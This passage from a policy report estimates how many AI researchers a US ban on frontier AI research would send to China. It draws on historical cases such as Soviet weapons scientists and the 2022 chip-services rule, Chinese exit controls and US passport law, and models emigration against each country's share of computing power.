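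A foreign laboratory wouldn't have to match today's American pay to hire these people. Meta's offers were so high because several rich companies were bidding for the same few researchers, and a US ban would remove most of those bidders. After the Danish scheme cut taxes for qualifying foreigners, their pre-tax pay fell by 5% to 10% relative to that of other foreigners, because employers could offer less and still attract them. Similarly, a Chinese company could offer a displaced engineer well under their current salary and still beat every legal offer in California.

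## Measures that keep experts from taking their skills abroad

A government that wanted to stop a Chinese company from hiring displaced engineers could pay the engineers to do permitted work, forbid them to help foreign projects, or prevent them from leaving. Governments have tried all three with other experts. Western donors paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, the United States forbade Americans to help make advanced chips in China, and China now limits foreign travel by some of its AI researchers.

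### Grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

Tens of thousands of people worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Soviet Union. After it broke up in 1991, they could leave for any country, and their salaries and research funding collapsed (PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*). According to the Arms Control Association, Western governments feared that impoverished experts would sell their skills to states such as Iran and North Korea.

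One response was the International Science and Technology Center, the model for the funding in MIRI's draft treaty. The United States, Russia and other founders agreed to create it in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian projects. When the center selected a project, it paid the scientists directly and tax-free, often for part-time work at the institutes that already employed them. The grants encouraged scientists to stay but did not require it.

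Few former weapons scientists are known to have gone to hostile states, but nobody kept a reliable count. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 emigrants from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. That is about 1% of the around 30,000 staff Biopreparat had at its peak, though the share among its scientists must have been higher because many staff were technicians or support workers. The emigrants went to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and the adviser said nobody knew how many had reached countries suspected of wanting biological weapons. Many leading Russian scientists in other fields also took posts in the United States and Europe, while thousands of others left science altogether, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a 2002 paper by Irina Dezhina and Loren Graham.

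Weak demand for their skills may have done as much as the grants to keep experts from taking those skills abroad. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at a Biopreparat laboratory, wrote that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and reportedly got no response. A frontier AI engineer would have no such trouble finding a foreign employer.

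The best evidence on how the grants affected scientists' willingness to leave comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it, and Ball and Gerber concluded that the aid programmes worked.

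The grants may not explain the whole difference. Scientists who applied for Western grants and won them probably had better contacts in the West and better prospects at home, so they might have been less interested in working for North Korea anyway. People who would consider a job also often don't take it, as the surveys of American scientists showed, and this survey covered only people who were still in Russia. It supports the view that grants reduce interest in working for hostile states, but it can't show how many departures they prevented.

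Knowledge sometimes leaked abroad even when scientists stayed home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that this increasingly happened through foreign specialists training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The equivalent under an AI ban would be an engineer who stayed in California and taught Chinese visitors how to run a large training job.

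The financier George Soros funded a simpler scheme. Shortly after the Soviet collapse, his foundation gave more than 28,000 scientists emergency grants of $500 each, about $14 million in all. For many of them, this was roughly a year's pay. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists just above and just below the eligibility cutoff. The two groups should have been very similar, so later differences were probably due to the money. For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled the number of papers they published and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

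However, the results on publications can't show whether the grants increased emigration or reduced it. A physicist who moved from Novosibirsk to MIT stayed in science but left Russia, and a longer list of publications makes it easier to get a job abroad.

The effect on output was large because the scientists had so little. Ganguli contrasts this with other studies in which research grants made hardly any difference. AI engineers are much better off, so a subsidy would have to be far larger to influence them. Replacing half of a $400,000 salary for each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would cost about $1 billion a year. The federal budget could cover that, but voters might object to subsidising some of the best-paid workers in the country.

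Paying scientists through their old institutes also had a drawback. A 2011 Lincoln Daily News article about the Moscow center quotes a critic who thought that supporting "weapons institutes" probably undid whatever good the aid did. Adriaan van der Meer, who ran the center, credited it with creating a civilian research community almost from scratch. An AI subsidy could have the same drawback if it went to laboratories that kept their training teams together and waited for Congress to repeal the ban. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reported that by 2011 Russia had also signalled that it would withdraw from the center. The headquarters later moved to Kazakhstan.

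### The 2022 rule on Americans in China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Most applied to goods, software or technical data, but one clause, which took effect five days later, applied to people's work.

Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control what "US persons" do anywhere in the world to support certain weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence services. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, people with asylum, American companies and anyone physically in the United States. The department announced that they would need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, because this support could contribute to those programmes or services.

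Without a licence, these people could not ship equipment or materials to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, service the equipment there, or help anyone else to do so. This applied even if the equipment contained no American technology. A plant counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- logic chips with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM memory chips of 18 nanometres or less
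- NAND flash memory chips with at least 128 layers

The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. But the clause didn't prevent anyone from travelling to China or living there. An American engineer could keep a job at a Chinese chip company as long as the work didn't support an advanced plant.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule covered. American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese memory-chip company, and some of Yangtze Memory's own American employees left. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop working on research and development. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior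 posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

Some executives stayed, and a widely shared post exaggerated when it claimed that every American in the industry had resigned overnight. At first, many companies stopped more work than the rule required because they were unsure what "support" meant. At the end of October the department explained that the term did not include purely administrative or clerical tasks. A year later the department exempted individuals who worked for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries, so the clause then applied mainly to Americans who worked for Chinese companies.

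The quick withdrawal is good evidence that many people will obey a ban on services when breaking it could send them to prison and end their careers. How much the loss of their labour slowed China down is less clear, because the same package also cut off equipment and the two effects are hard to separate. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, but SMIC had probably mastered much of that process before the rule.

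The rule also left two legal ways to continue, one of which was to employ people from other countries. Dutch and Japanese engineers were not US persons, and their governments restricted equipment exports in 2023 but did not adopt an equivalent rule for their citizens. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the wider controls as a bet that resistance from industry and partner countries would eventually give way.

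The other was to give up American citizenship. Gerald Yin founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley. The company's earlier annual reports listed him as an American, and the report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen. Renouncing citizenship is expensive for many wealthy people, because the United States taxes them as if they had sold their assets the day before. But an AI researcher can do it if another country will accept them as a citizen.

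Knowledge has also moved to China through people the rule didn't cover. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an advanced chip-printing machine with the help of former ASML engineers. Some of them worked under false names, and recruits received large signing bonuses. The prototype had not yet made working chips. A service ban by one country can't prevent this kind of recruitment, but the project shows that reproducing a technology takes a lot of time and money even with experienced people.

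Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule discouraged foreigners from settling in the United States. But it gives Chinese-born engineers who might want to work in China one day a reason not to become U.S. permanent residents or citizens. An AI ban with a similar clause would create the same incentive in a field where more of the experts come from China.

### China's restrictions on its AI staff

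China has restricted people's movements as well as their work. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, so the table separates what the government has published from what journalists have reported.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Warnings to AI founders and researchers not to visit the US | Press report |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Press reports |
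| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus barred from leaving China | Press report |
| April 2026 | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Official order |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private companies need approval to travel | Press report |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for people who break technology export rules | Regulation in force |
| September 2026 | Some of their spouses and children need approval too | Press report |
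| 16 October 2026 | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft |

It was unclear whether the government or DeepSeek's managers had ordered the travel limits, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees were affected (The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*). Engineers were told that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. The distinction between company policy and government guidance is blurred in practice, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

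By May 2026, Chinese government agencies were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies to get approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but it was now also choosing people at private companies for their individual importance to the country. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) noted in its summary of the report that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

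The Manus case shows how the Chinese government can act against people who have already moved abroad. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research and coding. In summer 2025 it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, and that December Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

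On 27 April the agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this the first time China had reversed a completed deal under its security review rules for foreign investment. The published decision was one sentence long and gave no explanation. Meta complied, and in August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

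China therefore stopped an American company from owning Manus, but it isn't clear that it got the company's people back. The employees had already moved to Singapore, and the order concerned the sale, not where they lived. China could detain the founders only because they agreed to come to Beijing, and other Chinese founders abroad may now refuse such an invitation.

### The 2026 exit rules and draft export controls

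The State Council, China's cabinet, published new exit and entry rules in July 2026. Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentioned travel safety warnings but not technology. The important clause for AI staff, in Article 4, lets ministries stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism's translation). The clause sets no time limit. Officials normally have to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security.

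Lawyers disagree about how broad the clause is. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that it requires an actual violation, so the government can't use it to keep someone in the country merely because of their job or employer. They add that the rules create no general system of exit approvals. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, reads the clause as clearly allowing exit bans on national security grounds even without a violation. The text fits the Han Kun reading better. But a law in force since 2013 already lets ministries stop citizens who might endanger national security from leaving, so the difference may matter little in practice.

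If Song and Guan are right, the new rules don't explain the travel approvals Bloomberg reported, which people need because of their importance, whether or not they have committed an offence. Those approvals may be based on the older law, employers' policies or informal pressure. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how China applies the rules (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

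The draft export controls could make violations easier to commit. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The prohibited technologies would include core technology from large models trained on important sensitive state data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). The list is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)).

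Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or even a conversation could count as exporting controlled technology, and to review cases where staff plan to join a foreign competitor. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory accepts a job in London after describing a restricted training method during the interviews. If the government treats that conversation as an unlicensed export, it can use Article 4 to cancel the move.

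### What exit controls cost

No public figures show how many AI researchers China's measures have kept at home. Most leading researchers who trained in China were already staying, so many of the people restricted might have stayed anyway. The measures probably do keep people in China if they have handed their passports to their employers, at least for now.

The restrictions may also encourage other people to leave sooner. Bloomberg suggested in its May report that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers, presumably before they become important enough to be restricted. China would then lose the whole career of someone who might otherwise have left for a few years and come back. The restrictions could also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit.

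If the US banned AI research, the most important effect of China's travel limits might be on researchers considering a move there. An engineer who left San Francisco for a frontier laboratory in Beijing might later need permission to visit family in California. Chinese citizens would be most exposed and are also the most likely to go. The limits could therefore offset some of the appeal Chinese laboratories would gain from a US ban, but it is too early to measure this effect. The 2025 NeurIPS data mostly predate the limits, and prominent scientists in other fields kept returning to China through 2026.

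### The right to leave

A democracy could not easily copy these measures. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation for countries that ratify it. The United States did so in 1992, while China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The covenant permits restrictions only if they are lawful and necessary for aims such as national security. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail this test.

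American courts can't enforce the covenant directly, because the Senate attached a declaration to that effect when it approved the treaty. In practice the stronger limits come from the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has set them mostly in cases about passports, which citizens generally need in order to leave the country:

- In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the court treated the right to travel as part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects. It ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports to suspected communists without clear authority from Congress.
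- In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), Congress had given that authority, and the court struck the law down. The law denied passports to all members of communist organisations, whatever they knew or intended and wherever they wanted to go.
- In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the court let the government refuse to approve passports for travel to Cuba, because the restriction applied to a place and not to a traveller's beliefs.
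- In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad, because his conduct was likely to damage national security.

A law that took passports from every frontier AI researcher would resemble the one in *Aptheker*, since it would apply to thousands of people regardless of their plans. The government would have a better chance in court if it could show that a particular person intended to take dangerous technology to a hostile country, but it would need evidence about each researcher, which is hard to collect before they leave.

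Taking away American passports also wouldn't keep Chinese citizens in the country, because they travel on Chinese ones. The government has a separate power to stop foreigners from leaving if their departure would harm the United States, and it used this power on Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 officials withdrew Qian's security clearance over alleged communist links. When he tried to return to China, they kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over American prisoners in China, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

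Detaining Qian only delayed the transfer of his skills, and his treatment by officials made him more determined to leave. A five-year delay would matter much more in AI than it did in rocketry, because AI methods change so fast. But holding hundreds of foreign researchers would surely deter others from coming, and few American politicians have defended such a policy. In 1974 Congress itself passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union had recently imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to leave.

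### Forbidding the work instead of the journey

American law has traditionally controlled what citizens do for foreigners much more than where they go. Since 1954 the Atomic Energy Act has required Americans to get authorisation before helping to produce nuclear material abroad. Other laws require a licence to give military assistance to foreigners or to provide services to countries under sanctions.

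US law restricts the services Americans can provide abroad, as two criminal cases show. In 2021 three former members of US intelligence agencies and the military agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle criminal charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. They were free to move there but had no licence to provide that service. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer, gave a talk in North Korea in 2019 after the State Department had refused him permission for the trip. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to break sanctions by providing services and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

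A service ban is easier to defend in court because a researcher can still emigrate, change jobs and speak freely about most subjects. The First Amendment would still limit such a ban. Export rules generally exempt published research, and a law that stopped people from publishing or teaching ordinary AI science would face a serious constitutional challenge. A rule against running training jobs for a foreign laboratory would be legally safer because it would restrict paid technical work more than speech.

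Enforcement is the main weakness. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors could not arrest an engineer who stayed there. The threat of arrest would matter most to people who wanted to return, had family or property in the United States, or travelled through countries that extradite to it. It would be a considerable deterrent to someone who expected to come home after a few years in Beijing, but would have little effect on someone who planned never to return.

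### Tools for a US AI ban

The most useful addition to a ban would probably be a licence requirement for US persons who help to train frontier models abroad. It would cover both remote work and emigration, avoiding a problem in German embryo law, under which leaving permanently could be legally safer for researchers than working with foreign colleagues from home. It would also stop American companies from moving a project to a foreign subsidiary. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would have prohibited Americans from advancing AI in China, but a restriction limited to China would still let them do so in Britain, France and the Gulf states.

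In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that US persons might need a licence to support the training of AI models for Chinese companies if they knew that the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. The department's power under the 2018 act depends on such uses, so a general ban on helping with frontier training would need a new law, which Congress could pass together with the domestic ban.

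Congress could also impose a waiting period on the few people who know the most sensitive methods. After the Emirates case, it barred people who leave certain intelligence posts from working for foreign governments for 30 months. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that keep some staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year, on full pay. Much of an engineer's tacit knowledge would go out of date during a paid waiting period, which would cost less than subsidising the whole field for years. Existing laboratory staff might object that they never agreed to it. The period would also have to begin as soon as the ban took effect, before they signed foreign contracts.

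Funding for permitted work would complement these rules, because the penalties don't help a researcher who has lost a job. The Soviet grants are weak evidence that such funding reduces emigration, but they at least suggest that it keeps people in research and makes hostile employers less appealing. Passport restrictions should be a last resort, imposed only on individuals and only with evidence and a court hearing.

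All of these tools work best on Americans and permanent residents. An engineer from China on an H-1B visa counts as a US person only while in the United States. A rule like the one from 2022 would therefore let the same engineer move to Beijing and join a frontier laboratory there. Congress could make it a crime to pass on training methods by adding them to the export control list, but prosecutors would struggle to prove what the engineer had remembered and could not reach the engineer in China. Permission to stay and a good job in the United States would probably do more than any penalty to keep such engineers from leaving.

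## Estimating how many researchers a US ban would send to rival countries

No past case is similar enough to a frontier AI ban to provide a departure rate, but together the cases suggest which groups would leave and where they would go. That is enough to estimate roughly how many researchers a US ban would send to China and how much they could do there.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of restriction | Share who left | Where they went | What the others did |
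|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin AI researchers in the US, 2019–2025 | None on the research | 13% in six years | Ten of the 13 to China | Worked at US universities and companies |
| US stem cell rule, 2001 | Funding limit | Unknown; a brief, uncertain rise | Britain, or California within the US | Found other money, used approved cell lines or changed topic |
| German embryo law, from 1991 | Domestic prohibition | Unknown | Unknown | Imported cells or avoided the field |
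| German primate research, 2014–2020 | None; protests and a prosecution | One known laboratory | China | Some continued |
| China Initiative, 2018–2022 | Investigations of individuals | Perhaps 3% to 5% in 2021, close to the earlier trend | About two thirds to China or Hong Kong | Published slightly less; some avoided Chinese partners |
| H-1B cap cut, 2004 | Immigration limit | About 400 jobs abroad per 1,000 visa refusals | India, China and Canada | Unknown |
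| US funding cuts, 2025 | Funding limit | About 13 extra per 100 new foreign physics PhDs | Unknown | 71% were still in the US |
| Soviet weapons scientists, 1990s | None; salaries collapsed | About 1% of Biopreparat's peak staff | US, Europe and elsewhere | Did civilian work or left science |
| US chip-services rule, 2022 | Prohibition that follows citizens abroad | Does not apply: many Americans stopped work in China | Does not apply | Some kept their jobs in China |
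| Tax changes | None | Per 1% fall in take-home pay: about 1% fewer foreign star inventors, 0.03% fewer nationals | Mostly other rich countries | Stayed |

The German embryo law is the closest match in kind to an AI ban, but it is one of the cases with no emigration figure. Departures rose most clearly among new foreign graduates, who had to find a job anyway. In the cases where many of the researchers who left went to China, most of them had come from there.

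A frontier AI ban would probably drive out more people than most of these restrictions did. It would apply in every state and to privately funded research, and most of the people affected work for companies that can transfer whole teams abroad. Many are foreign, and some would lose their right to stay in the US when they lost their jobs. Everyone affected would also need new work at once, as new graduates do.

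Other factors would keep people at home. Unless the ban was very broad, engineers could move to permitted AI work, often in the same city. Those who wanted to continue frontier research would find few countries with enough chips for it. Chinese companies also have less money for salaries than American ones. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. But Chinese companies can offer shares instead of cash, and Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are already giving engineers shares to keep them.

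### The formula and its inputs

The number of people who leave is only part of the estimate. For each group of researchers, the rival's gain is:

gain = people × excess probability of leaving × share going to the rival × output there relative to before

Adding the figures for each group gives the total, measured in units of one researcher's former output in the United States. If ten people move and each gets half as much done as before, rival countries gain the equivalent of five researchers.

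The calculations below estimate how many of 1,000 leading AI researchers working in the United States would move to rival countries in the first three years of a ban. China is the only rival included until the comparison of national and joint bans, which also covers other countries.

In the Carnegie Endowment's sample for 2025, 13% of researchers are of US origin, 89% of those work in the United States, and 34% of the whole sample works there. US-origin researchers therefore make up about 34% of researchers in the United States (13% × 89% ÷ 34%). KrASIA cites a Chinese-origin share of 38% for 2022, and adding the rise of four percentage points that Carnegie reports gives 42%. The remaining 24% come from India, Europe and elsewhere.

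| Input | US origin | Chinese origin | Other origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 340 | 420 | 240 |
| Baseline departure rate per year | 0.5% (assumption) | 2.3% (measured, small sample) | 2% (borrowed) |
| Share of leavers who go to China | 20% (assumption) | 77% (measured, small sample) | 5% (assumption) |

The figures for Chinese-origin researchers are the most important inputs. They come from the 100 people whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed for six years, and the 77% is based on only 13 people who left. The 2% for researchers of other origins comes from US-trained scientists of all nationalities, about 10% of whom left within five years. It may be too low because that group includes Americans.

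If 0.5% of US-origin researchers moved abroad each year, about a tenth would be abroad after 20 years, close to the 11% in Carnegie's sample. The sample also implies that about a third of those abroad are in China. Many of these are probably Chinese citizens who returned home, a group that is less common among US-origin researchers settled in the United States, so the table uses a lower share of 20%.

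The 5% for other origins is a guess based on how few foreigners work in Chinese AI. China was still struggling to recruit them in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, the ban doubles every group's baseline departure rate for three years. The added probability of leaving is three times the yearly baseline rate, or 6.9 percentage points for Chinese-origin researchers.

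In the second scenario, departures triple for one year and then return to normal. This pattern is based on the stem cell case, in which moves abroad may have risen briefly and then fell back. The size of the increase is an assumption, because the publication data for that case don't give a departure rate. If departures instead rose to 5.3 times the usual level, as foreign job offers to stem cell scientists did, the result would be a little more than twice as high.

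The third scenario uses the studies of pay and tax. It assumes that a ban halves researchers' pay and that 49% of foreign-origin researchers and 2% of US-origin researchers leave as a result. The scenario is deliberately extreme, since the 49% figure also includes foreigners who never arrive.

| Per 1,000 researchers | US origin leaving | Chinese origin leaving | Other origin leaving | All leaving | Going to China |
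|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline for three years | 5 | 29 | 14 | 48 | 24 |
| Three times the baseline for one year | 3 | 19 | 10 | 32 | 16 |
| High response to pay | 7 | 206 | 118 | 330 | 166 |

All these departures are in addition to those that would happen without a ban. About 24 of the 1,000 would move to China over three years even if there were no ban. If the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies had the same mix of origins, a ban would send about 120 more of them to China in the first scenario, 80 in the second and 830 in the third.

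The first two scenarios leave out people whom visa rules would force to leave. No public data show how many frontier staff have visas that depend on their jobs. If 100 of the 420 Chinese-origin researchers did, and a third of those found no new sponsor in time, 33 would have to leave. At the usual share, about 25 of them would go to China, which would double the result of the first scenario. A temporary permit to stay would prevent most of these departures.

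### How much computing power emigrants would have

Engineers who move from San Francisco to Beijing can bring their skills but not their chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap is widening, with the US share of new computing power reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch estimate reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

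Dividing each country's share of computing power by its share of leading researchers gives the difference per person:

(72 ÷ 34.2) ÷ (10 ÷ 40.6) ≈ 8.5

A leading researcher in the United States therefore has about 8.5 times as much computing power as one in China, on average. This measure is crude because companies use much of that computing power to serve customers, and the count of researchers misses many Americans who don't publish.

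Having an eighth of the chips doesn't mean getting an eighth of the work done. A simple way to describe the relationship is:

relative output = (computing power per researcher there ÷ computing power per researcher before)^a

If a = 0, chips make no difference to output, and if a = 1, a researcher with half the chips produces half as much. The true value is unknown and probably differs between people who design algorithms on paper and people who run large training jobs. If we assume a = 0.5, halfway between these values, an emigrant to China would produce 8.5^−0.5, or about 34%, of their former output.

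For Chinese-origin researchers in the first scenario, the full calculation is 420 × 0.069 × 0.77 × 0.34 ≈ 7.6. The other two groups add about 0.6 between them, for a total of about 8, which means the 24 people who moved would do as much research in China as about eight of them did in America. The totals for the other two scenarios are about 5 and 56.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the eight in the first scenario.

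| Assumption | Range tried | Gain per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Excess probability of leaving | Stem cell spike to high pay response | 5 to 56 |
| Output in China relative to before | 12% to 100% | 3 to 24 |
| Chinese-origin share of staff | 15% to 42% | 4 to 8 |
| Chinese-origin leavers who go to China | 50% to 90% | 6 to 9 |
| Other leavers who go to China | 5% or 20% (as above) to 50% | 8 to 11 |

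The excess probability of leaving changes the estimate most, by a factor of about ten, and output in China changes it by almost as much. The 15% figure is the share of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 who have a Chinese degree, and using it would halve the estimate for a company with a similar staff. Chinese-origin researchers account for more than 90% of the total, so Americans' willingness to move to China would hardly affect it unless a ban completely changed their behaviour.

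The output term could also change over the life of a ban. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington let those firms rent American computing power, the ratio would fall to between three and five by 2030. If it enforced strict controls, the ratio would be between five and 17, depending on how fast China expanded its own chip production. After adjusting for the number of researchers, a ratio of three would raise the output term from 34% to about 53%, and a ratio of 17 would lower it to about 22%.

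Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to catch up with American ones soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

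But Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent foreign data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding both of these sources. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total.

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on data centres in third countries to restrict the renting of computing power (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A data centre needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five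 countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying American companies. If officials enforce the rule, emigrants who join a Chinese company won't easily get round the shortage by using chips elsewhere in Asia.

Legal exports could undo much of this. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A ban could make such sales more tempting, because American companies buy most of the world's new AI chips, and Nvidia would have to look for customers elsewhere if they stopped training frontier models. Congress would therefore need to keep export controls in place when it passed a ban, or Nvidia might sell rival countries the chips that would make emigrants productive.

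The national average may also be misleading, because researchers work for particular projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a commentary on a forecast of AI development, says that American and Chinese chips are both scattered among many companies, and that DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's supply. In the forecast, however, China gathers 10% of the world's computing power in one national project, as much as a leading American company has. An emigrant who joined a project like that might lose no computing power, which would put the output term near 100% and the gain in the first scenario near 24.

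Emigrants who went to countries other than China would have even less computing power to share. The United States and China together have received about 82% of computing power since 2022, which leaves 18% for all other countries. American companies own some of the data centres in those other countries, and a ban could stop the companies from using them for frontier training.

### When AI systems do part of the research

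AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones, and laboratories have for years used AI for ordinary tasks such as writing code and making chips run efficiently. If a model could build its successor without human help, which is called full recursive self-improvement, the number of researchers in a country might matter much less than the number of chips. Rhodium Group judges that full recursive self-improvement is not yet possible but may be getting close.

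In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that computing power increasingly turns into research labour, because a laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Automation would raise a in the formula. If a were 0.8 instead of 0.5, an emigrant's output in China would be about 18% of its level before the move, rather than 34%, and the gain in the first scenario would be about four researchers, rather than eight.

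But automation also lets a small team do more. Someone who knows how to organise thousands of AI agents into a research programme could be far more useful to a Chinese laboratory than an additional ordinary researcher. That knowledge is new, so fewer people in China are likely to have it. Automation would therefore make the average emigrant less valuable, but it might make a few exceptional ones more valuable.

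### Staff who favour limits

The scenarios also assume that researchers want to continue the banned work, and many might not. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and later had 1,324 (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

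If all the signatories were technical staff at the top companies, they would make up about a quarter of the roughly 5,000 people in those jobs. The true share is probably lower, since people in other jobs and at smaller companies could sign too. If a quarter of researchers refused to do banned work abroad, and their mix of origins was the same as everyone else's, the number going to China in the first scenario would fall from 24 to 18. This reduction is useful, but smaller than the effect of changing most other assumptions.

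Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to stay in the US if a ban passed. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate halt or a ban by one country. Many signatories could therefore oppose a unilateral ban without contradicting the letter, and some might move abroad if one passed. Signing also carried little risk for some of them, because their own employers approved. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI agrees that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

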